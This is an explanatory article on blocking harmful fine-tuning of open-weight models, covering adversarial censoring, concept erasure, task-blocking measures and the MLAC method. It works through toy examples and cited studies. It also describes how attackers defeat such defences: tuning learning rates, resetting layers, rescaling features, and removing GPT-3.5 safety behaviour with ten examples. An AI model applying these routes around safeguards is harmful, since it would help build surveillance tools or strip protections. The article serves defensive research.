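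A year later, *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (Barrett, Kementchedjhieva, Elazar and colleagues, 2019) repeated the mention experiments for gender and age to test whether the attackers had learned anything general. On tweets from the same collection, by people who were not in the training data, attackers using the censored features scored 53.7% for gender and 53.5% for age. On other Twitter samples, blogs, hotel reviews and social media posts, the same attackers scored between 48.3% and 52.6% in seven of the eight tests. The exception was age on blogs, at 55.1%.

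So most of the gender and age leakage came from quirks of one collection of tweets. This matters for misuse because a government that wants to profile people needs a classifier that works on people outside its training data. But attackers on the *uncensored* features did no better on outside data, scoring 50.3% to 51.6%. The original network apparently held little general information about gender or age, so these experiments are a poor test of whether censoring can remove such information.

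The race result is better supported. Barrett and colleagues did not retest it, and in 2018 the attacker had scored 59.7% on 166,000 tweets that played no part in the censoring. But those tweets came from the same corpus, and its race labels were estimates based partly on the words people used. Barrett and colleagues described their results as "orthogonal" to the main finding of 2018, that adversarial training doesn't always remove an attribute. They changed the standard of evidence by asking that an attacker succeed on data from elsewhere before anyone concludes that a model's features reveal gender.

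### Better erasure from frozen features

Researchers have since come much closer to stopping fresh classifiers from recovering the attribute. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, tested earlier methods on three text datasets, using features from a BERT model fine-tuned for the desired task. Even with the best earlier method, fresh classifiers beat chance by 12 to 14 points. Their method, Obliviator, directly reduces a measure of the statistical dependence between the features and the attribute, without training against an adversary. It brought fresh classifiers down to about chance.

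Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, proved that two conditions together guarantee that an attribute is completely erased and everything else is kept. The features must be statistically independent of the attribute, and a decoder given both the features and the attribute must be able to reconstruct the original input perfectly. The proof assumes that the attribute is independent of everything else worth keeping, and real training only approximates the two conditions. Still, when they erased gender from the features of short biographies, accuracy at predicting gender fell to roughly chance, while accuracy at predicting profession was about 74%, compared with 61% for the best version of Obliviator.

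These methods are useful to a company that keeps its model private and shares only the features. They do much less for an open-weight model, because they add a module on top of a finished network, and users can leave that module out.

Training the module and the network together doesn't necessarily solve this. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues put a small "scrubber" network on top of BERT and trained both against an adversary. In one of their Twitter experiments, a fresh classifier that predicted gender from the scrubber's output scored 48.6, where guessing scores 50. A classifier that used BERT's own output, one stage earlier, scored 62.3.

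### When the features can change

In *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, Song and Shmatikov (2019) tested what happens when someone retrains a censored network. They trained a five-layer network to tell men from women in photographs of 500 people, and used an adversary to hide each person's identity. Then they kept the network up to a chosen layer, added a new classifier, and fine-tuned the result to recognise individuals from a small set of labelled photos. They compared its accuracy with that of a network trained from scratch on the same photos.

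Without censoring, the pretrained network led by 7 to 15 points. When Song and Shmatikov censored only the last layer, as earlier researchers had done, it still led by 1.5 to 7.4 points, depending on the strength of the censoring and the layer they built on. Censoring the last layer barely changed the layers below it, which hold general features. Song and Shmatikov found that networks trained for quite different tasks on faces develop similar general features.

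Censoring the lower layers, by contrast, sometimes hindered fine-tuning. With moderately strong censoring of the first layer, every retrained network did 1.5 to 8 points worse than one trained from scratch, while accuracy at telling men from women fell by 4.5 points. With the strongest setting, that accuracy fell by 45 points, to chance level. These results come from one small network and one dataset. Song and Shmatikov also used a fixed fine-tuning recipe, whereas a determined attacker would try many.

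*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) suggests why fine-tuning can undo erasure so easily. It reports that erasing a concept often leaves a network's weights close to their old values, and that later fine-tuning moved them almost straight back, even when the new training data was unrelated to the erased concept.

The min-max objective does not prevent this. It makes $L_{\text{adv}}(\theta, \phi)$ high for every classifier $\phi$ at the current weights $\theta$, but someone who fine-tunes the model only needs a low loss at some other weights $\theta'$ within a few gradient steps. In the toy network at $w = 0$, the loss is 0.69 whatever the value of $v$, so censoring is perfect, yet a single step recovers $s$. To make fine-tuning fail, a developer has to measure the loss at $\theta'$, after the steps, as MAML does. Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues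 treat adversarial censoring as the version of their method with zero steps of simulated fine-tuning. In their experiment, censoring made no visible difference once they had fine-tuned the model.

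## What it means to block a task

No defence against harmful fine-tuning can hold out against unlimited data and computing power, so Mitchell and colleagues set a more limited goal, which they called task blocking. The released model should stay useful for its desired tasks, but adapting it to the harmful task should take so much data or computing power that an attacker "would rather start from scratch".

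### The attacker's search

The attacker in this definition has the released weights, some data for the harmful task and a set of adaptation procedures to try. An adaptation procedure specifies everything needed to turn starting weights and data into a finished model, including the learning rate, the number of steps and which layers to freeze. The attacker tries the procedures and keeps whichever works best. A richer attacker can try more of them.

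So the defender has to withstand the attacker's best recipe, which may be much better than a typical one. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, fine-tuned a range of defended language models at several learning rates. Some defences that lasted hundreds of steps at a low rate lasted only dozens at a higher one. A developer who tested only the low rate would have badly overestimated those defences. It also makes little sense to call a model blocked without saying which recipes it resists, because an attacker who tries fifty recipes can succeed where one who tries five fails.

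The model must stay useful, because otherwise a file of random numbers would count as perfectly blocked. Mitchell and colleagues counted a model as useful if it makes good predictions as released or if other people can still fine-tune it for desired tasks. They mainly studied the first kind of usefulness.

### The cost in data

Their first measure applies to an attacker with few examples and no cheap way to get more:

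$$\mathcal{E}^{n}_{\text{data}}(\theta) = \max_{f \in \mathcal{F}} M\big(f(\theta, D_n)\big) - \max_{f \in \mathcal{F}} M\big(f(\theta^r, D_n)\big)$$

$D_n$ is a dataset of $n$ examples of the harmful task, $f$ is a recipe and $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of recipes. $\theta$ is the released weights, so $f(\theta, D_n)$ is the finished model. $M$ is a score such as accuracy, where higher is better. $\theta^r$ is a random set of weights for the same network. The first term is the best score the attacker can get from the released model, and the second is the best they can get from random weights with the same data and the same search budget. The difference is the few-shot performance improvement. (The 2022 version by Mitchell and colleagues prints a minimum in place of each maximum, but the attacker wants the highest score, so the maximum is correct.)

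Suppose a government wants to sort posts into those by dissidents and those by other people. It has 100 labelled posts, half of each kind, and tries three recipes. These accuracies are invented:

| Recipe | Ordinary pretrained model | Blocked model | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train only the head | 74% | 52% | 55% |
| Train everything, low learning rate | 82% | 58% | 57% |
| Train everything, high learning rate | 79% | 63% | 62% |

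The ordinary model's improvement is 82 − 62 = 20 points, and the blocked model's is 63 − 62 = 1 point. A developer who tested only the first recipe would have found the blocked model three points worse than random weights and concluded that it was completely blocked.

Mitchell and colleagues average the improvement over several dataset sizes and call a model ideal if the average is zero or less. This average can hide an improvement at a particular size. Suppose the blocked model's best accuracy is 50% with 10 posts and 84% with 1,000, while random weights reach 56% and 80%. If the improvement at a size in between is 1 point, the three improvements are −6, 1 and 4 points, which average about −0.3. The model therefore counts as ideal, yet a government with 1,000 posts still gains four points by using it. The −6 doesn't make up for this, because an attacker who does worse with the released weights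 can switch to random ones. The figures for each dataset size are therefore more useful than the average.

### The cost in computation

If data is cheap, a random network may eventually learn the task just as well, and the main benefit of pretraining is that it saves time. The second measure fixes a target performance $p$ and compares the computation needed to reach it:

$$\mathcal{E}^{p}_{\text{compute}}(\theta) = C(\mathcal{F}, \theta^r, p) - C(\mathcal{F}, \theta, p)$$

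$C$ is the work required to try recipes from $\mathcal{F}$ until one produces a model that reaches $p$. It could be measured in arithmetic operations, training steps, hours, or settings tried. A blocked model should save the attacker no work, so the ideal saving is again zero or less.

Mitchell and colleagues defined this measure but left it for later work. Their experiment measured only the cost in data.

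Figures in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) show how the second measure works. The researchers fine-tuned BERT-tiny, the same small network as in the 2023 experiment, to tell world news from business news, with a target of 75% accuracy and a sufficiently low loss. The ordinary pretrained model reached the target in about 75 steps, while a randomly initialized one had not reached it after 1,000, so pretraining saved at least 925 steps. They also trained a copy that had already learned the task to forget it. That copy needed about 252 steps to relearn the task, so its weights still saved an attacker roughly 750 steps or more compared with random initialization. Forgetting made the attack about three times slower than it was with the ordinary model, but did not come close to blocking the task.

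Those counts are for the best of three learning rates and leave out the steps an attacker would spend on the other two. The 2023 definition includes those steps, which matters because some defences work partly by making a good learning rate harder to find. In *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026), the attacker tries four learning rates, and at the highest one training breaks down on the protected model but runs normally on the unprotected one. Researchers also have not agreed on a unit for measuring an attack. Casper and colleagues list tokens, steps, compute and effort as competing options.

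### What "self-destructing" refers to

An attacker can fine-tune a self-destructing model as usual, but ends up with a poor classifier because the model has lost its head start on the blocked task. The model has no mechanism that detects tampering or triggers a response. In Stanford HAI's *Can Foundation Models Be Safe When Adversaries Can Customize Them?* (2023), Henderson explained that when an adversary tried to repurpose the model, it behaved much like a randomly initialized one, so the adversary gained little over starting from scratch.

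Mitchell and colleagues took the name from mechanisms that stop adversaries from using tools for harmful purposes. They mention hidden "self-destruct triggers" only as an idea for future work. (*Self-Destructive Language Model*, from 2025, uses a similar name for models that really do break down under harmful fine-tuning.)

### Refusal training and unlearning

Refusal training changes how a model responds to requests, whereas task blocking is meant to limit what someone can retrain the model to do. A model that refuses to write malware may still be able to write it, and then an attacker only has to remove the refusal. Henderson reports that he and other researchers overrode many of the safety features of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten harmful examples, for $0.20. Mitchell and colleagues recommend using both methods, since refusal training deals with people who only type requests and blocking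 deals with those who retrain the model.

Unlearning, which means training a model to lose some knowledge or ability it already has, is closer to task blocking. Developers often test the model as released and consider unlearning successful if the model can no longer answer questions about a dangerous subject. The test for task blocking is how well the model does after someone has tried to teach it the subject again. *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* (2023) lists the two as separate strategies.

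Rosati, Carbo and colleagues give an example of two models that look identical before an attack and respond to it in opposite ways. The input $X$ is either 1 or −1, and the right answer is $X$. The network multiplies the input by two weights, $a$ and $b$, so its output is $abX$, and the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(ab-1)^2$. One copy has $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, and the other has $a = 0$ and $b = 0$. Both always output 0, which gives no information about the right answer, so both would pass an unlearning test on their outputs.

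The gradient is $b(ab-1)$ for $a$ and $a(ab-1)$ for $b$. In the first copy, these are −1 and 0, so one step with a learning rate of 1 moves $a$ to 1 and solves the task. In the second copy, both gradients are 0, so gradient descent never changes either parameter. A developer can find out which copy resists only by fine-tuning them.

Rosati and colleagues also proved that this problem is general. No guarantee based only on how much information the released model contains rules out relearning in a single step. An attacker can rewrite some models' weights so that every output stays the same but fine-tuning goes faster. The researchers proposed measuring resistance by the number of steps that the fastest attack in a chosen family needs, which is close to the search in the 2023 definition.

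Unlearning did slow relearning in BERT-tiny, but a developer who wants to claim that a task is blocked has to attack the model and measure the result. Casper and colleagues report that attackers have consistently undone even the best safety tuning and unlearning methods within dozens of fine-tuning steps.

### Easy tasks, plentiful data and reset layers

Some tasks are so easy that pretraining barely helps. Before Mitchell and colleagues replaced all the pronouns in the biographies for their experiment with "they" or "their", a randomly initialized network could identify gender with over 90% accuracy after only ten examples. No pretrained model could improve on that by more than ten points, so every model would score close to the ideal of zero without any defence, even though the attacker would still have an excellent gender classifier.

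A low score on the first measure can therefore mean either that the defence worked or that the task needed no pretraining. A reader needs both terms of the subtraction to tell which. Task blocking can only remove the advantage that pretraining gave, so it is worth attempting only for tasks where that advantage is large.

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with plentiful data is harder to stop. If a random network can learn the task from the available data, the developer can at best make the attack as slow as training that network. How much protection this gives depends on the task. Training a small classifier from scratch might take an hour on a laptop. For a task that requires fluent language or expert knowledge, starting from scratch means repeating the pretraining. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) estimates that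 training Meta's Llama 2 models cost around $6 million. By contrast, Casper and colleagues note that thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. A defence that survives thousands of steps can therefore still fall far short of the 2023 standard.

Casper and colleagues also say it is unclear how much a shortage of data will hold attackers back. If it doesn't, the measure that Mitchell and colleagues left for later matters more than the other. Neither measure helps against an attacker who can afford to train a large model from scratch, and Rosati, Zeng and colleagues leave such attackers out of their analysis.

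An attacker can also replace the weights in some layers with random ones, keep the rest, and then fine-tune. In the two-weight example, the copy with both weights at 0 is stuck only until someone changes $b$ to another number, after which it learns normally. The task is still blocked in the 2023 sense, because the released weights gave the attacker no advantage over random ones.

In a larger network, a partial reset might remove the block and keep much of the benefit of pretraining. Mitchell and colleagues reply that resetting layers destroys some of what made the model worth downloading, which makes the attack harder. That is true, but how much harder depends on where the block is. If it is mostly in the top layers, an attacker can reset those and keep the general features below. Song and Shmatikov found that such features survived in their face-recognition network when they censored only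 the last layer.

The definition covers this attack as long as $\mathcal{F}$ includes recipes that reset layers. If one of those recipes resets every layer, the attacker can always do at least as well with the released model as with random weights, so the lowest possible score is zero. The search in the 2023 experiment did not include resets, so its results don't show whether the block would have survived them.

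### Are random weights the right yardstick?

Both measures compare the released model with random weights, which makes sense if the attacker's only alternative is to start from scratch, but attackers usually have other options. Mitchell and colleagues point out in their review of access restrictions that malicious users can "simply turn to this alternative" if an equally capable open model exists. They can get around task blocking in the same way.

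Suppose the government in the invented example could also download an older, unblocked model and reach 79% accuracy with its 100 posts. It would get 82% with the new model if that model were unblocked, and would otherwise use the old one and get 79%. The block reduced the new model's improvement over random weights from 20 points to 1, but it lowered the accuracy the government could reach by three points. A much weaker block that held the new model to 75% would have had the same effect on the government.

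Kapoor, Henderson and colleagues recommend judging an open model by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond that of existing technology, closed models or other relevant alternatives. OpenAI made this kind of comparison before it released gpt-oss. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then compared it with other open and closed models (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). The fine-tuned model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" capability level in both areas. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), another open-weight model already matched or nearly matched the larger gpt-oss model on most of the biology tests. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

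If each model is compared to the best one already available, the baseline rises as better models are released. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* warns that small increases in risk can add up over many releases, even if each looks acceptable. If ten developers in turn each release a model three points better at a harmful task than the last, the total gain is 30 points, yet each developer can say that their own release hardly mattered. Comparing each model to random weights avoids this problem, because random weights don't get better at the task over time.

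Random weights are a good baseline for comparing blocking methods because they show how much of pretraining's advantage each method removes. But they are a poor guide to whether a particular release is safe, or whether blocking it would achieve much, because both depend on what other models an attacker could download. Developers can't recall the unblocked models already in circulation, so blocking a task is valuable only when the new model is well ahead of them, and it stays valuable only if competitors block the same task.

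### Choosing the task in advance

To block a task, the developer has to know what it is and have data for it, which is a demanding requirement. Task blocking therefore offers no protection against harmful uses that the developer has not foreseen. Yet Mitchell and colleagues motivate the technique with past misuses that they say the models' creators had not foreseen, including the fine-tuning of GPT-J on 4chan posts.

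Their defence is that security teams already work this way. In red teaming, defenders act as attackers to look for harms, then prevent the ones they find. Nobody expects a red team to find everything, and Mitchell and colleagues present blocking as an addition to other safeguards that gives more confidence about "certain known harmful tasks". This seems reasonable for the most serious dangers, because developers have a fair idea of what they are. OpenAI, for example, knew to test gpt-oss for biology and cybersecurity. The defence is less convincing for surveillance or harassment, where there are many possible tasks and a small change may be enough to get around a block. Mitchell and colleagues themselves note that a state could avoid predicting identity directly and instead predict a closely correlated feature, with the same harmful result.

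The developer's data is also only a sample of the task. An attacker will have a different dataset, perhaps in another style or language, and the block has to work on that data too. Mitchell and colleagues left this problem to future work. Collecting the data also carries risks. To block the design of nerve agents, a developer would need a dataset about designing them, which someone could steal. Other harmful material can distress the people who label it.

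Someone also has to decide which uses are harmful. In 2022 Mitchell and colleagues declined to offer a framework for this and left the choice to each model's creator. In 2023 they added that such judgements can reflect biases and should consider a range of perspectives. They also pointed out that standard licences for these models already list forbidden uses. The comparison is fair, but exceptions are easier to make under a licence, because a developer can give a researcher written permission to do something it forbids, while a block in the weights obstructs everyone who downloads the model.

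Gender identification shows why exceptions matter. A government could use it to persecute people, but a researcher may also need it to check whether a hiring system treats women unfairly. Kapoor and colleagues say one benefit of open models is that more people get to decide what a model may do, but task blocking gives some of that power back to the developer.

Some harmful tasks are also hard to separate from useful ones. Casper and colleagues give the example of offensive hacking and defensive cybersecurity, which draw on closely related abilities. If two tasks need the same features, a developer may not be able to make one difficult to learn while keeping the model good at the other.

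## How MLAC reverses the objective

An attacker searches for a good fine-tuning recipe after the model's release, when the developer can no longer respond. MLAC, which Mitchell and colleagues proposed, runs a small version of that attack before release. At every training step, it fine-tunes a temporary copy of the model on the harmful task and measures how well the copy learned it. Then it changes the original so that the next copy will learn less. A second loss, on the desired task, keeps the original useful.

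### The algorithm step by step

The developer supplies a pretrained model, a dataset for the desired task, a dataset for the harmful task, and the number $K$ of fine-tuning steps to simulate. The model consists of a feature extractor with weights $\theta$ and a head $w_d$ for the desired task. MLAC adds a second head, $w_h$, for the harmful task, and an inner learning rate $\alpha$. These two belong to the simulated attacker, or adversary. Training then repeats these steps:

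1. Draw a fine-tuning procedure from a set that stands in for the recipes a real attacker might try.
2. Draw a batch of desired-task examples, $K$ batches of harmful-task examples for fine-tuning, and one more harmful batch for scoring.
3. Copy the feature extractor and the adversary's head. Fine-tune the copy for $K$ steps on the harmful batches with learning rate $\alpha$, and save the weights after each step. This gives $K$ copies, from $(\theta_1, w_1)$ to $(\theta_K, w_K)$.
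4. Compute the harmful loss of every copy on the scoring batch.
5. Compute the desired loss of the original model, which has had no harmful fine-tuning.
6. Move $\theta$ so that the desired loss falls and the average harmful loss of the copies rises.
7. Move $w_h$ and $\alpha$ so that the same average falls.
8. Move $w_d$ so that the desired loss falls, then discard the copies.

(The printed listing computes the desired loss with the original pretrained weights, but it can only act as a counterweight if it uses the current ones.)

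In practice, Mitchell and colleagues narrowed the set in step 1 to ordinary fine-tuning with near-optimal settings, such as $K$ steps of Adam, a popular optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight. The training therefore prepares the model only for recipes of that kind, though the model may also resist others.

Step 4 scores every copy because an attacker can stop early. A model that fails at the harmful task after 16 steps but performs it well after five is no use as a defence. But MLAC averages the copies' losses, while a real attacker would keep only the best copy. If one copy out of 16 learned the task well, the average loss would barely change.

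Step 6 takes the most computation. The original weights affect the copies only through the fine-tuning steps, so the update needs a meta-gradient, as in MAML.

### Opposite aims for the same loss

Steps 6 to 8 amount to two minimizations that run side by side:

$$\min_{\theta,\,w_d}\;\; L_d(\theta, w_d) \;-\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} L_h(\theta_k, w_k)$$

$$\min_{w_h,\,\alpha}\;\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} L_h(\theta_k, w_k)$$

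$L_d$ is the desired loss and $L_h$ the harmful loss. The average harmful loss appears in both lines with opposite signs, because MLAC trains the adversary's head and learning rate to make the attack succeed and the shared weights $\theta$ to make it fail. The inner loop is trained to learn the harmful task, and every step updates both the copied feature extractor and the copied head to lower the harmful loss. Only the outer update to $\theta$ is meant to raise it.

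Without a trained adversary, the outer loop could satisfy this objective too easily by finding weights on which one particular head and learning rate do badly. A real attacker would then choose others. A trained head probably also makes a short simulation more realistic, since the simulated attack starts partway to a solution instead of spending its few steps on a random head.

MAML's meta-objective, for comparison, is

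$$\min_\theta \sum_i L_i(\theta_i')$$

where $\theta_i'$ is the result of fine-tuning on task $i$. The two methods differ in these respects:

| | MAML | MLAC |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the outer loop on the loss after fine-tuning | Lowers it | Raises it |
| Loss before fine-tuning | Not in the objective | Desired loss, which training lowers |
| Tasks in the inner loop | Many, from a pool | One harmful task |
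| Copies that count | The last one | All $K$, averaged |
| Starting head | Part of $\theta$, with the same aim | Separate from $\theta$, with the opposite aim |
| Inner learning rate | Usually a fixed setting | Learned, with the opposite aim to $\theta$ |
| Start of meta-training | Random weights | Pretrained weights |

Finn and colleagues had mentioned that MAML could also learn its learning rate, and Meta-SGD did so, but in both cases the learning rate and the starting weights serve the same goal. MAML also trains on a pool of tasks, which pushes it towards weights that suit new tasks. MLAC uses a single harmful task, and nothing in its objective requires the block to extend to a related task or a different dataset.

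One outer step on a model with a single weight shows the reversal. Suppose the desired loss is $\tfrac12\theta^2$, the harmful loss is $\tfrac12(\theta-1)^2$, $K$ is 1, and all learning rates are 0.1. Training starts at $\theta = 0$, the best value for the desired task. The inner step moves a copy of $\theta$ to 0.1, where the harmful loss is 0.405. The meta-gradient of that loss is $0.9 \times (0.1 - 1) = -0.81$, and the desired loss has a gradient of 0. MAML would move $\theta$ to 0.081, closer to the harmful solution at 1, while MLAC moves it to −0.081, farther from it. In the same step, the adversary's learning rate rises from 0.1 to 0.19, because a larger inner step would have lowered the harmful loss further.

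### With no inner steps, MLAC is adversarial censoring

If $K$ is 0, no fine-tuning takes place. The only copy to score is the model itself with the adversary's head attached, and the inner learning rate has no effect. The two lines become

$$\min_{\theta,\,w_d}\; L_d(\theta, w_d) - L_h(\theta, w_h), \qquad \min_{w_h}\; L_h(\theta, w_h)$$

This is Edwards and Storkey's objective with $\lambda = 1$, as long as the calibration step described below is off. Mitchell and colleagues can therefore compare the two methods directly, because a larger $K$ changes only how much fine-tuning happens before MLAC measures the harmful loss.

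### Calibration: when a wrong answer gives away the right one

Maximizing the loss on a question with two possible answers has a loophole, because it favors a model that is always wrong, and reversing that model's answers makes them all right. For example, two fine-tuned copies of a model might classify four biographies, two labeled A and two labeled B. The flipped copy gives every right answer a probability of only 1%. The uninformative copy is just as confident, but it is right about one biography with each label and wrong about the other.

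| Right answer | Probability from the flipped copy | Probability from the uninformative copy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 99% |
| A | 1% | 1% |
| B | 1% | 99% |
| B | 1% | 1% |
| **Average loss** | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| **Average loss after calibration** | 0.0001 | 0.69 |

The uninformative copy is better blocked than the flipped copy because it gives an attacker no information about the correct answers. The flipped copy has a higher raw loss and an accuracy of zero, but an attacker can reverse its answers and get all four right.

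Calibration closes the loophole by letting the adversary correct a copy's answers before MLAC scores them. A head with two possible answers produces two scores, which the software then turns into probabilities. On a biography labelled A, the flipped copy's scores are −2.3 for A and 2.3 for B. MLAC multiplies each pair of scores by a two-by-two matrix $W$, the same for the whole batch, and chooses the matrix that makes the right answers as probable as possible:

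$$W_k = \operatorname*{argmax}_{-1 \le W \le 1}\; \sum_i \log p\big(y_i \mid W m_k(x_i)\big)$$

Here $m_k(x_i)$ is the pair of scores that the $k$-th copy gives example $i$, $y_i$ is the right answer, and every entry of $W$ must lie between −1 and 1. For the flipped copy the best choice is

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

which turns the scores −2.3 and 2.3 into 4.6 and −4.6. All four answers are now right with near certainty, and the loss drops to 0.0001. For the uninformative copy no matrix helps, and the best choice is all zeros, which gives every answer a probability of 50% and a loss of 0.69. MLAC then uses these corrected losses in the outer loop. It solves for $W$ with software that can also compute how the solution would change if the scores changed, so the meta-gradient takes the correction into account.

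Without the limits on $W$, the flipped copy would have no best matrix, because larger entries would always lower its loss a little further. $W$ can also always be all zeros, so with two possible answers the calibrated loss can never exceed 0.69. The outer loop therefore can't improve its objective by making copies more and more confidently wrong.

The correction is limited because it can reverse or shrink the scores but can't shift them. Suppose a copy gives scores of 2 and −2 to both As, and 3 and −3 to both Bs. The best matrix leaves a loss of about 0.67, so the copy looks almost perfectly blocked. But an attacker can still separate the As from the Bs without a mistake by using the difference between the two scores, which is 4 for the As and 6 for the Bs. A head with an adjustable offset could do this, so the adversary's own head has to cover the cases that the matrix misses.

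### A bowl-shaped loss leaves little to block

The one-weight example can be solved exactly, which shows how the choice of $K$ affects the result. To keep the formulas short, score only the last copy and fix the inner learning rate at 0.1. Each fine-tuning step shrinks the distance to the harmful solution by a tenth, so after $K$ steps the harmful loss is $0.81^K$ times what it was. The outer objective is

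$$\tfrac12\theta^2 - \tfrac12\,c\,(\theta-1)^2, \qquad c = 0.81^K$$

With $K = 0$, $c$ is 1, the squares cancel, and the objective is just $\theta - \tfrac12$. It has no minimum. Training would push $\theta$ towards minus infinity, ruining the desired task to make the harmful one ever worse. (This toy has no head. In adversarial censoring, a retrained classifier can always fall back on guessing, which limits how high its loss can go.) For any larger $K$, the minimum is at $\theta = -c/(1-c)$:

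| Starting weight | Desired loss | Harmful loss after a 16-step attack | Extra steps for the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no defence) | 0 | 0.017 | 0 |
| −0.76 ($K = 4$) | 0.29 | 0.053 | 5.3 |
| −0.04 ($K = 16$) | 0.0006 | 0.018 | 0.3 |

Simulating a longer attack produces a weaker defence here. Sixteen steps bring the copy close to the harmful solution from any reasonable start, so moving the start gains almost nothing and damages the desired task. MLAC actually averages the losses of all the copies, and the early ones still have high losses, so the best starts are further out, at −1.54 for $K = 4$ and −0.35 for $K = 16$. The attacker then needs about nine extra steps for $K = 4$ and three for $K = 16$.

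Even that small delay disappears if the adversary can learn its learning rate. At a rate of 1, a single step solves this harmful task from any starting point. The harmful term then drops out of the objective, and the best starting weight is 0, which provides no defence. Letting the adversary learn its rate keeps the developer from mistaking a badly tuned attack for a blocked task.

The only way to hinder the attacker in this example is to start further from the harmful solution. In their study of the limits of slowing convergence, Rosati and colleagues consider the same approach for large models and find little promise in it. Pretrained weights already lie close to good solutions for many tasks, and methods that deliberately increase the distance have not worked.

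The example is too pessimistic about bowl-shaped losses in one respect, which is that a single weight gives the bowl only one steepness. With more weights, a bowl can be steep in one direction and nearly flat in another, and gradient descent is then slow. Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, analysed this for an attacker who freezes the feature extractor and trains only a linear head with a squared loss. If $\sigma_{\max}$ and $\sigma_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest curvatures, then after $t$ steps the head's weights $w_t$ satisfy

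$$\|w_t - w^*\|^2 \le \Big(1 - \frac{\sigma_{\min}}{\sigma_{\max}}\Big)^{t}\,\|w_0 - w^*\|^2$$

where $w^*$ is the solution. The ratio $\sigma_{\max}/\sigma_{\min}$ is the condition number, and a large one allows slow progress. The developer can influence it because the feature extractor determines the curvature that the attacker's head will face.

The censored toy network with features $t$ and $ws$, where the harmful task is to report $s$, shows how. For a linear head with weights $v_1$ and $v_2$, the average loss is

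$$\tfrac12 v_1^2 + \tfrac12 (w v_2 - 1)^2$$

The curvature is 1 along $v_1$ and $w^2$ along $v_2$. If the developer sets $w$ to 0.01, the condition number is 10,000. Gradient descent does not converge along $v_1$ at learning rates of 2 or more. At a rate of 1, the error in $v_2$ shrinks by 0.01% per step, so reducing it tenfold takes about 23,000 steps.

This defence is easy to get around. The attacker can multiply the second feature by 100 to make both curvatures equal to 1, after which one step is enough. The defence also isn't always available. Zheng and colleagues show that if the harmful and desired data have the same strong and weak directions, no feature extractor can make one task slow and the other fast.

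### Starting near a saddle point

The other toy case is the two-weight network, whose output is $abX$ and whose harmful loss is $\tfrac12(ab-1)^2$. With both weights at exactly 0, gradient descent never moves. A real training run would only get close to that point, so suppose both weights start at 0.01. With a learning rate of 0.1, harmful fine-tuning goes like this:

| Step | $a$ and $b$ | $ab$ (the goal is 1) | Harmful loss |
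|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.0001 | 0.500 |
| 16 | 0.046 | 0.002 | 0.498 |
| 30 | 0.172 | 0.030 | 0.471 |
| 40 | 0.417 | 0.174 | 0.341 |
| 50 | 0.782 | 0.611 | 0.076 |
| 60 | 0.965 | 0.931 | 0.002 |

After 16 steps the loss has fallen by less than half a percent, so MLAC with $K = 16$ and this learning rate would treat the starting point as an almost complete block. An attacker who gave up at step 30 would reach the same conclusion, but by step 60 the network has learned the task.

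The point where both weights are 0 is a saddle point. The surface is level there, but curves down if the weights move in the same direction and up if they move in opposite directions. Near the saddle, each step multiplies both weights by about 1.1, so they grow exponentially, but progress is invisible for a long time. Starting ten times closer adds only 24 steps. Delaying an attacker for 1,000 steps would require starting weights of around $10^{-41}$, and the attacker could undo that at once by adding a little random noise to them.

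The attacker has faster options:

- With a learning rate of 0.5 instead of 0.1, the attack takes 13 steps.
- Resetting both weights to 0.5 before fine-tuning cuts it to 18 steps.
- If $a$ belongs to the head, the attacker can attach a new one with $a = 1$. With $b$ still at 0.01, the attack takes 16 steps.

The last option also breaks the defence with features $t$ and $ws$. Once the attacker unfreezes $w$, the second term of its loss is the same as the loss here, with $v_2$ in place of $a$ and $w$ in place of $b$. The task took about 23,000 steps with a frozen feature extractor, but takes 16 when the whole network can change. A block has to depend on weights that the attacker wants to keep, because the attacker can replace any others.

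These starting weights were easy to choose by hand, and the toy example has no desired task to protect. In a real network, the outer loop has to find such starting values for millions of weights, and those values must also give a low loss on the desired task.

### Local optima, saddle points and plateaus

Mitchell and colleagues explain MLAC with a sketch of a loss surface. An ordinary pretrained model starts at a point from which fine-tuning can descend to a good solution for either the desired task or the harmful one. MLAC moves the model to a point from which fine-tuning can still reach a good solution for the desired task, but is more likely to get stuck in a poor local optimum or near a saddle point on the harmful task.

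The sketch is an intuition, and the paper's experiment measured accuracy without examining the shape of the loss. The two toy cases suggest when the intuition could be right. The attacker's fine-tuning has nowhere to get stuck in a single round bowl, and although it can get stuck at the saddle on the other surface, this only delays the attack.

Expanding MAML's objective for small learning rates shows why a flat region matters. After one small inner step, the harmful loss is roughly $L_h(\theta) - \alpha\,\|\nabla L_h(\theta)\|^2$. The outer loop can raise this value by increasing the harmful loss or shrinking its gradient. In the bowl these two conflict, because the loss is exactly half the squared gradient, so the slope is steep wherever the loss is high. At the start of the saddle example, the loss is 0.5 but the squared gradient is only 0.0002. A lasting block needs a region like that,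 where the harmful loss is high and almost level. The region must also stay level along the path that fine-tuning takes and overlap with weights that are good for the desired task.

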